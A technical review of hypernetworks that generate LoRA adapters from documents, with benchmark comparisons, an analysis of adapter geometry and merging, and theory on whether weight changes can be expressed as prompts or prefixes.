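ΔW = P(h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + …)Q,

with learned matrices P and Q. If Ph is a token's value and Qᵀh its key, this is exactly the matrix S that linear attention builds from a context. The difference is that the target model is an ordinary softmax transformer, so S is an added weight matrix and not a replacement for attention. New text only adds more terms to the sum. The plain sum made training unstable, because it stretched some inputs enormously and shrank others almost to nothing. The fix was to split a compressed version of the sum into rank-one parts, keep the 128 strongest and give them all the same strength.

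The generator trained first to repeat a text and to continue it, and then on instructions and questions. Training on repetition alone left the adapted model's perplexity on continuations at 34.3, compared with 7.4 after training on both repetition and continuation. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and 1 is perfect.) In a test of memory for conversations averaging 2,500 tokens, Mistral 7B scored 40.2 with the adapter, 66.0 with the conversation in its prompt and 8.1 with neither.

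SHINE uses the target model itself to compress the document. It appends 148 learned "memory tokens" to the text, and the model processes the whole sequence with a trained LoRA adapter of its own. The memory tokens' vectors at every block form a grid with at least as many numbers as the adapter needs. A four-layer transformer passes information between memory tokens and between blocks, and the system then takes the entries of A and B directly from the grid. Late blocks can therefore influence the changes to early ones, whereas in Doc-to-LoRA the change to a block depends only on vectors from the blocks before it. Training used 6 billion tokens of text to repeat and complete, then questions with correct answers. In conversations about web passages, the model scored 55.6 with SHINE's adapter, 69.4 with the passage in the prompt, and 23.2 with no passage.

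*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIK, which keeps the document at full length. For each document token, CLIK mixes the vectors from all the model's layers in learned proportions. It then takes a blank grid of "weight tokens", each representing one piece of the adapter, and refines them through 12 blocks of attention. In every block, the weight tokens exchange information within and across layers, and each one also attends to the document. CLIK is trained to minimize the same kind of divergence as Doc-to-LoRA.

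| System | What it reads | How it generates the adapter | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adapter | Token vectors at each block | A sum of outer products between learned matrices | Attention's output matrix |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Token vectors at each block | Eight learned queries, one block at a time | The MLP's last matrix |
| SHINE | Memory tokens at all blocks | A transformer over the memory tokens | All attention and MLP matrices |
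| CLIK | A mixture of all layers for each token | A transformer over the pieces of the adapter | All three MLP matrices |

### The four systems on the same questions

Zhong and colleagues compared all four on Qwen3-4B. They retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on CLIK's training data and had them produce adapters the same size as CLIK's. The first column below is the average F1 score on six question-answering benchmarks. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer is in the model's).

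The other two columns come from tests that a model can't pass by guessing. In one, the researchers replaced a single fact in a passage with an invented value. In the other, they wrote passages about people and places that don't exist.

| Setup | Six benchmarks | Altered fact | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 50.4 | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 72.5% | 67.4% |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 53.2% | 54.6% |
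| No document | 16.8 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Generative Adapter | 12.4 | – | – |

Doc-to-LoRA's average is lower than the score with no document, more because of the form of its answers than their content. On SQuAD, its recall was 79.1% but its precision only 20.2%. The questions came with an instruction to output only the answer, and the retrained Doc-to-LoRA kept giving longer responses. Its original training had included such instructions with the questions, but CLIK's training data had none. Part of CLIK's benchmark average therefore reflects how well it follows an instruction that none of the retrained systems had practised.

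The tests with invented values are a better measure of what the adapters hold, and the order is the same on them. CLIK's longer training, which took three times as much computing time as Doc-to-LoRA's, doesn't explain its lead. A smaller variant, which shares most of the adapter between documents and generates only 1.5 million numbers for each one, took less time to train than Doc-to-LoRA and still averaged 26.4. The lead seems to come from the attention between pieces of the adapter, which lets each piece depend on the others. Removing that attention while keeping the generator the same size lowered the average from 30.0 to 11.4.

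In the tests reported in *SHINE*, Generative Adapter beat SHINE by 70.3 to 63.6 on SQuAD, but SHINE led by 59.0 to 40.8 on HotpotQA, where questions draw on two articles. The ranking of the two methods is not settled, since the SHINE team ran the comparison.

Simpler methods can also save memory. For a document of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B's stored keys and values take up 288 megabytes, and CLIK's adapter takes up 40.5 megabytes. SnapKV, which keeps only the most relevant keys and values, needed 36 megabytes and averaged 39.4 on the six benchmarks, well above CLIK's 30.0. But what SnapKV keeps depends on the question, so each new question takes another 186 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 for a finished adapter.

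### What gets lost

Adapters retain the gist of a text better than its exact wording. When Generative Adapter had to repeat a document from its adapter, its perplexity was 1.75, which corresponds to an average probability of 57% for each correct token, given the correct text so far. At that rate, the chance of sampling 20 correct tokens in a row is about 1 in 70,000. Always choosing the most probable token would do better but still not give dependable quotations. After 40% of its pretraining, SHINE had a perplexity of 1.32 on a mixture of repeating and completing text, or about 76% per token.

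An adapter can also retain a fact that the model then gives in answer to the wrong question. For example, the model might give the date of a treaty when asked for the date of an invasion. Derehag examined questions that Gemma answered correctly with the passage in its prompt but incorrectly with the released Doc-to-LoRA adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer was the right answer to another question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the model with no document.

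More training on the passage did not fix this. Derehag fitted adapters to individual passages using generated practice questions. Accuracy approached the prompted model's on facts the practice questions covered but fell on facts they didn't. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 did not reliably help, though the fitting lasted only ten steps.

The problem grows with the amount of material. *SHINE* reports tests in which irrelevant passages surround the relevant one. As the text grew from the relevant passage alone to 1,000 tokens, accuracy on SQuAD fell from 86.8 to 85.1 with the text in the prompt, and from 63.6 to 44.5 with SHINE's adapter.

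Adding separately generated adapters together is even worse. In another of Derehag's tests, Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.740 with only the relevant document's adapter and 0.198 when seven irrelevant ones were added. Shrinking all the adapters raised the score only to 0.301. Gemma scored 0.870 with all eight documents in its prompt, because attention can ignore irrelevant documents, while every adapter in a sum acts on every token of every question. Merging the documents into one adapter of fixed rank avoids the sum, but Yang and colleagues warn that the rank can become a bottleneck as documents accumulate.

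The gap widens on questions that take several steps. CLIK reached 65% of the prompted score on SQuAD but 44% on HotpotQA. SHINE came much closer to the prompt on HotpotQA, scoring 59.0 against 68.7, and beat it on 2WikiMultihopQA by 60.2 to 48.7. SHINE can outperform the prompted model because it trains on correct answers, but its advantage disappeared on long documents. A version of SHINE that reads a document chunk by chunk scored 32.7 on long HotpotQA texts, compared with 55.9 for the prompt and 27.0 for no document, so it recovered only about a fifth of the improvement from having the text in the prompt.

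Splitting a document is probably part of the trouble, because the facts needed for one answer can end up in different chunks. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found a similar effect with adapters made by ordinary training. For all four models tested, dividing long stories among several adapters gave worse answers than using a single adapter.

Evidence is mixed on whether adapters damage a model's other abilities. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the original question. Gemma scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.096 with an adapter made from it. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as one about its document, because every training question was. Zhong and colleagues found much less damage when they tested Qwen on general-knowledge questions it had answered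 correctly on its own. Qwen still answered 95.6% to 96.4% of them correctly with an adapter for an unrelated passage, across the three systems tested, and 97.8% with the passage in its prompt. The two teams used different models, training data and measures, so their results don't show how much damage is typical.

When a document contradicts what the model already knows, the model often still answers from its old knowledge. Zhong and colleagues changed facts in passages, such as the locations of famous landmarks. Qwen followed the edited text 84.7% of the time when the text was in the prompt, 56.1% with CLIK and 37.9% with Doc-to-LoRA.

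Hypernetworks are also weak on documents unlike their training data. Doc-to-LoRA was trained on samples of at most 2,344 tokens, and its two lowest scores were on long documents, including research papers. A version for Mistral 7B did no better on long documents than the model did without the documents, and Charakorn and colleagues do not explain why.

### A fixed adapter against a new patch for every token

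The exact identity has none of these failures because it uses the document again to compute the token-patch for every token. A generated adapter is applied to all later tokens without using the document again, and it works well only to the extent that the document and the questions resemble those in training.

The adapter's rank also limits it. A rank-8 adapter, like a static patch of the same rank, can supply corrections in at most eight independent directions at any block. Doubling the rank to 16 raised Doc-to-LoRA's relative score from 81.4% to 89.6% on SQuAD, but made no real difference on ROPES. Gemma also normalises the MLP's output, which is another obstacle to an exact match.

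Derehag showed how much the repeated use of the document matters by restricting which tokens in the prompted Gemma model could attend to it and measuring the accuracy of the model's answers.

| Tokens that can attend to the document | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.208 |
| Those of the question | 0.444 |
| Those of the answer | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.688 |

The model evidently keeps using the document while it writes. With the Doc-to-LoRA adapter and no document, it scored 0.633. Letting the adapted model attend to the document only while it wrote the answer raised the score to 0.658, closing a little under half of the remaining gap.

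## Do generated adapters resemble fine-tuned ones?

Ordinary fine-tuning can also store a document in a LoRA adapter, by training on the document's text or on questions about it. The weights of these adapters are very different from those that hypernetworks generate, but part of the difference may come from fine-tuning's random starting point. The comparison matters because if the adapters were much the same, we could regard hypernetworks as a shortcut to the result of fine-tuning.

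### How to compare two adapters

The factors B and A are a poor basis for comparison, because many pairs of factors have the same product BA. *LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared one task's fine-tuned adapter with 111 others. Tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar products, but their factors showed no such pattern.

One way to study the product is through its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose columns are orthogonal to each other and whose rows are too, and the singular values are the sizes of these pieces. If a rank-8 change has one singular value of 10 and seven of 1, the largest piece holds 93% of the squared size, so the change is almost rank-one. Huang and colleagues found that this concentration varies between parts of a model, so a fair comparison has to use the same matrices.

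Researchers can also measure whether two weight changes respond to the same input directions. The directions each change responds to span a subspace, and the overlap between the two subspaces is one if they coincide and zero if they are orthogonal. A simpler measure flattens each adapter into a vector and takes the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

None of these measures shows whether two adapters behave alike. Suppose a layer receives only inputs with two equal entries, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). Adapter P has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and adapter Q has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both add (2, 0) for the input (1, 1) and (6, 0) for (3, 3), yet their cosine is zero and they respond to orthogonal input directions. They differ only on inputs with unequal entries, such as (1, −1), for which P adds (2, 0) and Q adds (−2, 0).

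Fine-tuning can produce this pair. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the first step changes only B. If the training input is (1, 1) and the output should move towards (1, 0), a run that starts with A = (1, 0) can reach P after its first step, and a run that starts with A = (0, 1) can reach Q. Both runs use the same training data, and the adapters are orthogonal only because A started at different values.

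### Adapters for 500 passages

Yang and colleagues compared adapters from two hypernetworks, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, with adapters they fine-tuned on the same SQuAD passages. They fine-tuned one set to predict the next token in each passage and another to answer questions about the passage. The table gives the average size (Frobenius norm) of an adapter, the average cosine between adapters for different passages, and the "top-1 energy", the share of the whole collection's squared size that lies along its strongest direction.

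| Model | Source of the adapters | Size | Cosine between passages | Top-1 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Next-token training | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Question-answer training | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Next-token training | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question-answer training | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

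The last two columns show nearly the same thing, although Yang and colleagues present them as two findings, that generated adapters are more alike and that they are more concentrated. If n adapters of equal size have an average cosine of c, the strongest direction holds about c + (1 − c)/n of the energy. For 500 Doc-to-LoRA adapters this gives 14.6%, close to the measured 15.5%, and for SHINE it gives 88.8%. The energy figures describe the whole collection, so they don't show that the singular values of a single generated adapter are more concentrated than those of a fine-tuned one.

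To interpret the cosines, suppose each adapter is the sum of a part common to all passages and a part specific to its own passage, with all these parts orthogonal. The cosine is then the common part's share of an adapter's squared size, about 14% for Doc-to-LoRA and 89% for SHINE. Even without the common part, the generated adapters would be several times as large as entire fine-tuned ones, with sizes of about 28 for Doc-to-LoRA and 70 for SHINE. However, the size of a fine-tuned adapter depends heavily on how long and how fast it trains.

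The near-zero cosines of the fine-tuned adapters are harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues don't give the rank, random seeds or training settings behind them. In Gemma, Doc-to-LoRA changes a matrix with 9,216 inputs. If two rank-8 fine-tuning runs on that matrix had the same gradient but different random starts, the expected cosine between their adapters after the first step would be only about 8/9,216, or 0.001. So the adapters for two passages could have low similarity even if both passages required the same change.

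Later steps can bring such runs closer together. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) proves that in a simplified model of early training, the cosine between runs on the same task is positive on average, because they all descend the same gradient. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, the similarity was large enough to identify which pretrained model an adapter came from. Yang and colleagues' comparison needs a similar baseline, the cosine between two fine-tuning runs on the same passage with different seeds.

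### Do similar tasks get similar adapters?

Charakorn and colleagues present a two-dimensional map of the internal activations of Text-to-LoRA's hypernetwork as evidence that the hypernetwork tailors adapters to tasks. They made the map with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together. The map shows how the hypernetwork represents tasks, but it does not directly measure the distance between the finished adapters.

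*Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (2026) describes a system that generates an adapter for each problem. The paper compares adapters for 20 problems from each of five benchmarks, using a similarity measure that doesn't depend on how each weight update is factored. The average similarity within a benchmark ranged from 0.264 to 0.933, and adapters were most similar to others from their own benchmark. Adapters for two sets of Python problems were almost as similar across the sets as within one of them.

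*LatentSkill* reports the same kind of grouping for agent skills. After the first stage of training, the average similarity was 0.982 between skills from the same domain and 0.910 between household skills and search skills. Training on the agent's tasks raised both figures and moved the two groups 20.6% closer together. Skills for coding, finance and writing also formed separate groups, though the task training did not include them.

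The main comparison covers just eight skills, so the grouping is only suggestive. The similarity of 0.910 is at least as interesting as the gap between the groups, because it means that adapters for cleaning a mug and for searching the web have nearly the same weights. LatentSkill uses SHINE's architecture, whose adapters for unrelated passages were almost as similar.

### Turning an adapter up or down

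LatentSkill's adapters worked best at a moderate strength on both the seen and unseen parts of ALFWorld. On the unseen part, the success rate rose from 47.0% at strength zero to 70.9% at 0.5, then fell to 8.2% at 1.2. The best strength also depended on the task. On unseen heating tasks, the success rate at 0.6, the best overall strength on the seen part, was 21.7 percentage points lower than at the best strength for those tasks.

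*LatentSkill* describes this as continuous control over a skill. But if most of the adapter is common to all skills, changing its strength mostly changes the common part. Scaling the common and specific parts separately would show which produces the rise and the collapse.

Different documents may also need adapters of different strengths. *The Override Gap* (2026), as Derehag summarises it, found that Doc-to-LoRA's adapters have about the same strength for every document, which is too weak when a document contradicts strong prior knowledge in the model. Strengthening the adapter in selected layers improved accuracy.

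### Merging adapters

Yang and colleagues studied geometry in order to merge adapters for several documents into one of fixed rank. Their method works on the latents, the hypernetwork's internal vectors just before it produces the weights:

1. The hypernetwork computes latents for each document.
2. A small trained transformer compares the documents' latents and predicts a correction to their average.
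3. The hypernetwork's frozen final stage turns the corrected average into a single adapter.

They trained the transformer on groups of two to five SQuAD passages, so that the model would give the same answers with the merged adapter as with each passage's own adapter. The table gives F1 scores on new passages. With a separate adapter for each passage, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE 56.8.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
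|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum, rescaled to the size of one adapter | 26.6 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 21.7 |
| Average of the factors | 41.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Average of the products, cut to the original rank | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average of the latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
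| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

The cosines help explain why adding adapters without rescaling fails. When two adapters are added, the part they share doubles in size, while the orthogonal parts specific to each passage grow more slowly. For adapters of equal size, the sum of five from SHINE is about 4.8 times as large as one adapter, and so is the sum of ten from Doc-to-LoRA. Both sums score below 1. Rescaling corrects the size but shrinks each passage's own contribution.

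Yang and colleagues conclude that adapters are easier to combine as latents than as weights. Their evidence is good for the trained merger, especially with SHINE, but less convincing for plain averaging of latents. Averaging latents did about as well as averaging factors with SHINE, and better with Doc-to-LoRA. Doc-to-LoRA's final stage is a normalisation followed by a linear layer, which *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes as mapping the latent directly to the factors. Averaging before or after a linear layer gives the same result, so the advantage must come from the normalisation, perhaps because it restores the size that averaging removes.

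Derehag located some of the damage from summing adapters by using only the relevant document's adapter from Gemma's ninth block onwards and varying how many documents' adapters were active in the first eight blocks. With eight documents, the model scored 0.611, close to the 0.633 it scored with no document's adapter in those blocks. With 16 documents, the score fell to 0.111, so interference in the early blocks was enough to ruin the answers.

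LatentSkill avoids some of this interference by splitting each skill's text into components and including the shared ones only once. The test combined a skill for examining objects with one for picking them up, on 31 examining tasks. The examining skill alone succeeded on 21 tasks, the direct sum of both adapters on 20, and the component method on 25. This fits the idea that duplicating shared components hurts performance, but a difference of four or five tasks could be chance.

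### Why are generated adapters so alike?

One explanation is that every adapter has to make the model answer from stored knowledge, since the prompt no longer contains the text. Some systems have a separate component for this shared behavior. Doc-to-LoRA adds the same trained rank-8 adapter to every adapter it generates. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork with separate "bias queries" that generate the part of each adapter that doesn't depend on the context. If Yang and colleagues' measurements included Doc-to-LoRA's fixed adapter, it accounts for some of the 0.144.

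Zhong and colleagues report that the document-dependent part of a CLIK adapter is concentrated in a small, specific portion of the weights. If so, much of the rest is probably similar across documents.

Merging adapters from many documents is another test, because it dilutes what is specific to each adapter and leaves what they share. With 50 passages in one merged adapter, SHINE scored 21.5, compared with 5.0 for the model without any adapter. Doc-to-LoRA, whose adapters have less in common, scored 13.0, compared with 10.6. SHINE thus kept about a third of the gain from a single passage's adapter, and Doc-to-LoRA kept about 4%. Part of SHINE's remaining gain could come from a tendency to give short answers, which F1 rewards, and the trained merger may have strengthened that tendency.

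Fine-tuned adapters can share a behaviour too. According to Derehag, *Mostly Reading* (Pulici and colleagues, 2026) found that merging 16 or more trained adapters preserved 87–89% of their advantage on open-book questions, but only 12–16% on fill-in-the-blank tests of stored content. So adapters can share an effect on behaviour without having the high cosine similarities of generated ones.

The second explanation is a bottleneck, in which one network produces every adapter and so can reach only a small part of the space of possible weights. This must be true to some extent, but it doesn't predict how similar the adapters will be, since Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE each use a single generator and their cosines are 0.144 and 0.888 respectively. Doc-to-LoRA's latent also keeps some specific information. Derehag could detect the words of the right answer in it even when the adapted model answered incorrectly,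 although those words might still have been lost in the conversion to weights.

A third possibility is that reading a document and training on it lead to fundamentally different weight changes. Yang and colleagues' comparison can't establish this, because the methods also had different training targets. Doc-to-LoRA learned to imitate the model with the document in its prompt, while the fine-tuned adapters learned to predict the passage or answer questions. The context-distillation adapters that Charakorn and colleagues trained would be a better control, because they share Doc-to-LoRA's target, rank and location in the model.

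The common component has the most direct support of the three. How much it explains will remain uncertain until someone measures how random starts affect the fine-tuned adapters.

### Comparing activations

No published study appears to compare a model's activations under a prompt, a generated adapter and a fine-tuned adapter for the same document. Derehag came closest, replacing some of the adapted model's internal vectors with the prompted model's to find which computation the adapter fails to supply. Derehag also fitted adapters to single passages, but did so to test accuracy.

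The full comparison would be feasible with Gemma 2 2B and existing methods:

1. For several hundred passages, make a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, a context-distillation adapter and an adapter fine-tuned on questions and answers. Repeat the last two with different random seeds.
2. Run the model on the same question and the same answer text with each adapter, with the passage in the prompt, and with neither.
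3. At every block, subtract the vectors of the run with neither from those of the other runs. The differences show how each method shifts the model's activations.
4. For each method, subtract the average shift over all passages, which removes any general instruction to answer from memory.
5. Compare the remaining shifts. Runs that differ only in their random seed show how much similarity to expect from the same method, and adapters for the wrong passage show how much arises by chance.

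If Doc-to-LoRA's shifts were closer to the prompt's than those of question-answer training, the hypernetwork would have captured part of how the model processes a prompt. But if the distilled adapters were just as close, the similarity would be due to the training target. The middle blocks would be the most informative, because methods that lead to the same answer are likely to produce similar vectors near the output even if they compute it differently.

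## Can any weight change be written as a prompt?

For a single query, the exact theorems turn any prompt into a weight change. But given a weight change, such as a fine-tuned adapter, there is in general no context that makes the original model behave like the changed one.

Some weight changes can't be written as a prompt of ordinary text. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so it can receive only finitely many contexts. With its weights fixed, it can therefore produce only finitely many sets of next-token probabilities for a given query, but varying a single weight continuously usually produces infinitely many. A prompt might still come close to the effect of a weight change, and how close depends on what attention can do with the prompt.

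### Limits from the rank-one formula

In Dherin and colleagues' simplified block, the smallest token-patch is (Wd)aᵀ / |a|². The query alone determines the row aᵀ, so changing the context can change only the column Wd. That column depends on the context vector d, which in turn depends on what attention can output. A single softmax head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output stays within their convex hull whatever the context.

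Suppose the available value vectors are (3, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 0), and the first belongs to the query. Attention's output must then lie in the triangle with these corners, as the running example's with-context output (4, 2) does. A fine-tuned matrix could send (3, 4) to (20, 10). The original W, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), would give that product only if attention output (0, 10), which is far outside the triangle.

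Fine-tuning has neither restriction, because the rows and columns of its update can point in any direction. For a single query, only the freedom in the columns matters. The first matrix of an MLP often has about four times as many rows as columns, so its products span at most about a quarter of the available dimensions. A fine-tuned matrix can give a product outside that subspace, which the original matrix can't produce from any input. No prompt can then match that product inside the MLP, though one might still match the model's output.

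### Soft prompts and prefixes

Researchers can loosen some of these limits by training the prompt's vectors while the model's weights stay frozen. A soft prompt replaces the embeddings of the context's tokens with trained vectors that don't have to match any word. Prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) goes further by training separate vectors for these positions at every attention layer.

Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made of the vectors the model computes from it at each layer. The reverse is not true in either case. In Li and Liang's tests, training only the embeddings, as in a soft prompt, did significantly worse than training a full prefix. Longer prefixes helped up to about 200 positions for summarising text and 10 for describing tables.

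Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show how much more a soft prompt can do than a prompt made of tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⱽ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token query, but only V one-token prompts. The researchers built a small transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any of the Vⱽ assignments. The vector has one entry for each possible query, and the model looks up the answer there.

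### A prefix cannot reorder attention within a layer

Suppose a token in the query text gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens of that text. Adding a prefix vector adds a term to the softmax denominator but doesn't change the existing scores. If the prefix receives a share α of the attention, every other weight is multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.25, the weights become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, still in the ratio 6:3:1. In Petrov and colleagues' illustration, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can make it attend more to another word in the text.

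The effect on the output follows directly. If t is the output without the prefix and p is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

αp + (1 − α)t.

For t = (4, 4), p = (8, 0) and α = 0.25, this gives (5, 3). The vector p is the same for every query text, and the text affects only how strongly the prefix pulls the output towards p. A prefix of n vectors can pull the output towards different mixtures of n fixed vectors, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mixture stayed nearly constant across inputs. Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and therefore which tokens receive the most attention.

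The limit holds exactly only if the query text's vectors enter the layer unchanged, as they do at the first layer. By the second layer, the prefix has already shifted those vectors, which can change the attention among them. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Apart from scaling factors, each term the prefix adds to the attention score for a pair of tokens depends on at most one of the two. The prefix can therefore raise attention to tokens with a certain property, but it can't change the pretrained rule for matching one token with another, whereas fine-tuning can.

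### Tasks that a prefix can and cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers that process short sequences of numbers. The models had between one and 40 layers.

| Tasks in pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add one, add two | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
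| The same four | Sort ascending, then add one | 93% | – |
| The same four | Replace each number with its count in the sequence | 0–1% | 92% (rank-one LoRA) |

The model that had learned only ascending order attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but with a prefix the model still attended to the smallest numbers.

The model pretrained on four tasks received no indication of which one to perform, and did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector was enough to select a task. Attention's outputs formed a separate cluster for each task when the prefix was present, but had no visible relation to the upcoming task without it. Petrov and colleagues suggest that attention prepares all four answers in parallel and the prefix biases the MLP towards one of them.

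The counting task shows that the prefix's small size isn't the only problem. A prefix of 12 vectors scored 0% on the same four-layer model, even though it had exactly as many trained parameters as the LoRA adapter.

A score of 0% means that gradient descent found no working prefix, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The attention argument gives a good reason to expect failure in the one-layer sorting model, but there is no such argument for the deeper models. A large language model has also been trained on so many tasks that a "new" task may often combine old ones, such as sorting and adding 1.

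Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that makes a model misbehave shows that safety training masked a harmful skill without removing it. This is plausible, but it relies on a limit on prompting that they demonstrated mainly in toy models.

### Transformers that a prompt can fully control

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved an apparently opposite result. A single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function f on a sphere of sufficiently high dimension, given the right prefix. The construction has four steps:

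1. Spread N control points over the sphere.
2. For each control point p, make a prefix vector that stores both p and the target value f(p).
3. When a query x arrives, weight each prefix vector by exp(λx·p), which is largest for the control points nearest to x.
4. Output the weighted average of the stored values.

A one-dimensional version shows why precision requires a long prefix. Suppose the prefix stores x² at the points 0, 1 and 2, and the weights fall off with distance as a bell curve with a width of 0.25. At x = 1, the output is almost exactly 1. At x = 0.5, the points 0 and 1 count equally, so the output is 0.5 instead of 0.25. Storing another value at 0.5 reduces the output to 0.30.

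The theorem depends on hand-chosen weights. Each vector has separate slots for the input, the control point and the stored value. The attention scores compare the first two slots, the value matrix copies the third, and a large negative number stops the query from attending to itself. For functions of a sequence of T inputs, the construction needs T + 2 attention layers, regardless of the precision.

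In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved a similar theorem for a one-layer attention network, even when its weights are random and untrained. They solve a system of linear equations for soft-prompt vectors that make the attention scores imitate the bell curve. A solution exists with probability one, and the same soft prompt works for every query.

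The number of vectors can become very large. For functions with a limit on their steepness, Hsu and Lai's error rate implies that halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors if the inputs vary along one dimension, and 64 times as many if they vary along ten. The vectors also have to grow longer, although less so in a wider network.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompt by giving an eight-layer transformer a specially designed activation function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt, much as one computer can run any program.

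### Why the two results are compatible

Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation* that the universal constructions never need to reorder attention within the query text. The head that approximates f treats each input separately and looks up the answer in the prefix. If the answer depends on several inputs, built-in layers first combine them in the same way for every target function.

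The results also concern different models. Universality requires only that some transformer can be steered to any function, while the limits apply to a model that has already been trained. For example, if an MLP in that model has an all-zero weight matrix and nothing bypasses it, no prefix can recover the information lost there. Hsu and Lai's theorem covers almost all random weights, but only for a single layer and a one-token query, so there is no attention pattern within the query to change.

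Some impossibility theorems also rest on assumptions that real models don't meet. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that an earlier theorem about single-layer transformers requires value matrices to have full rank. In BERT-Base, a widely used language model, each head's value matrix typically has rank 64, while full rank would be 768.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with beliefs from pretraining and updates them on the prompt. On this view, some targets can be reached only by changing the weights. Suppose a model was trained only on coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails can make an ideal predictor give heads a probability of 50% on the next flip. But if that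 flip is heads, the 70% coin becomes more likely and the next prediction rises to 58%. No prompt can keep the prediction at 50% as the flips continue, but a weight change could.

### Prefixes and LoRA in trained models

Prefixes can do better on large pretrained models than the toy experiments suggest. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compared prefix-tuning with LoRA and full fine-tuning on reasoning problems. On GSM8K, with a Llama 2 model, prefix-tuning needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. In a separate comparison of adapter sizes, it reached that accuracy with 46% fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

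With Qwen2.5-7B, prefix-tuning scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The set has only 198 questions, so the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way. On AIME, a mathematics competition, no method improved on the original model's score of about 13%, and the weight-based methods lowered it to about 10%. The LoRA adapters changed only the key and value matrices, so the comparison doesn't cover MLP adapters, which did well on Petrov and colleagues' counting task.

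Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can sometimes add more new directions to a layer's value vectors than LoRA can. A LoRA adapter can act only on the vectors of the input text. If these span 20 dimensions, a rank-8 adapter can add at most eight new directions, and no adapter can add more than 20. A prefix of 32 vectors can add 32 if enough unused dimensions remain. The trained prefixes did use this freedom, since typically 70–90% of their squared size lay outside the main directions of the original value vectors.

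This theorem measures value directions, not attention patterns, so it is consistent with the limit on attention. A LoRA adapter on only the query and key matrices adds no value directions, but it can change the relative attention weights within the query text, which a prefix in the same layer can't do. Within one layer, therefore, each method can do something the other can't.

### One query and all queries

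Not every weight change can be written as a prompt, although for a fixed query every prompt's effect can be written as a weight change, provided that the vectors the patches divide by are non-zero. For example, if the output projection of every attention layer in a model is zero, nothing in a prompt or prefix can reach the query, but changing the MLP's weights still changes the answer.

In ordinary models, the gap is much narrower for trained prefixes than for text. If a prefix receives half of a head's attention and has the value 2u − t, the head outputs u, for any u. No context could produce (0, 10) in the earlier example, but this prefix can if its value is (−3, 16), because the average of (−3, 16) and (3, 4) is (0, 10).

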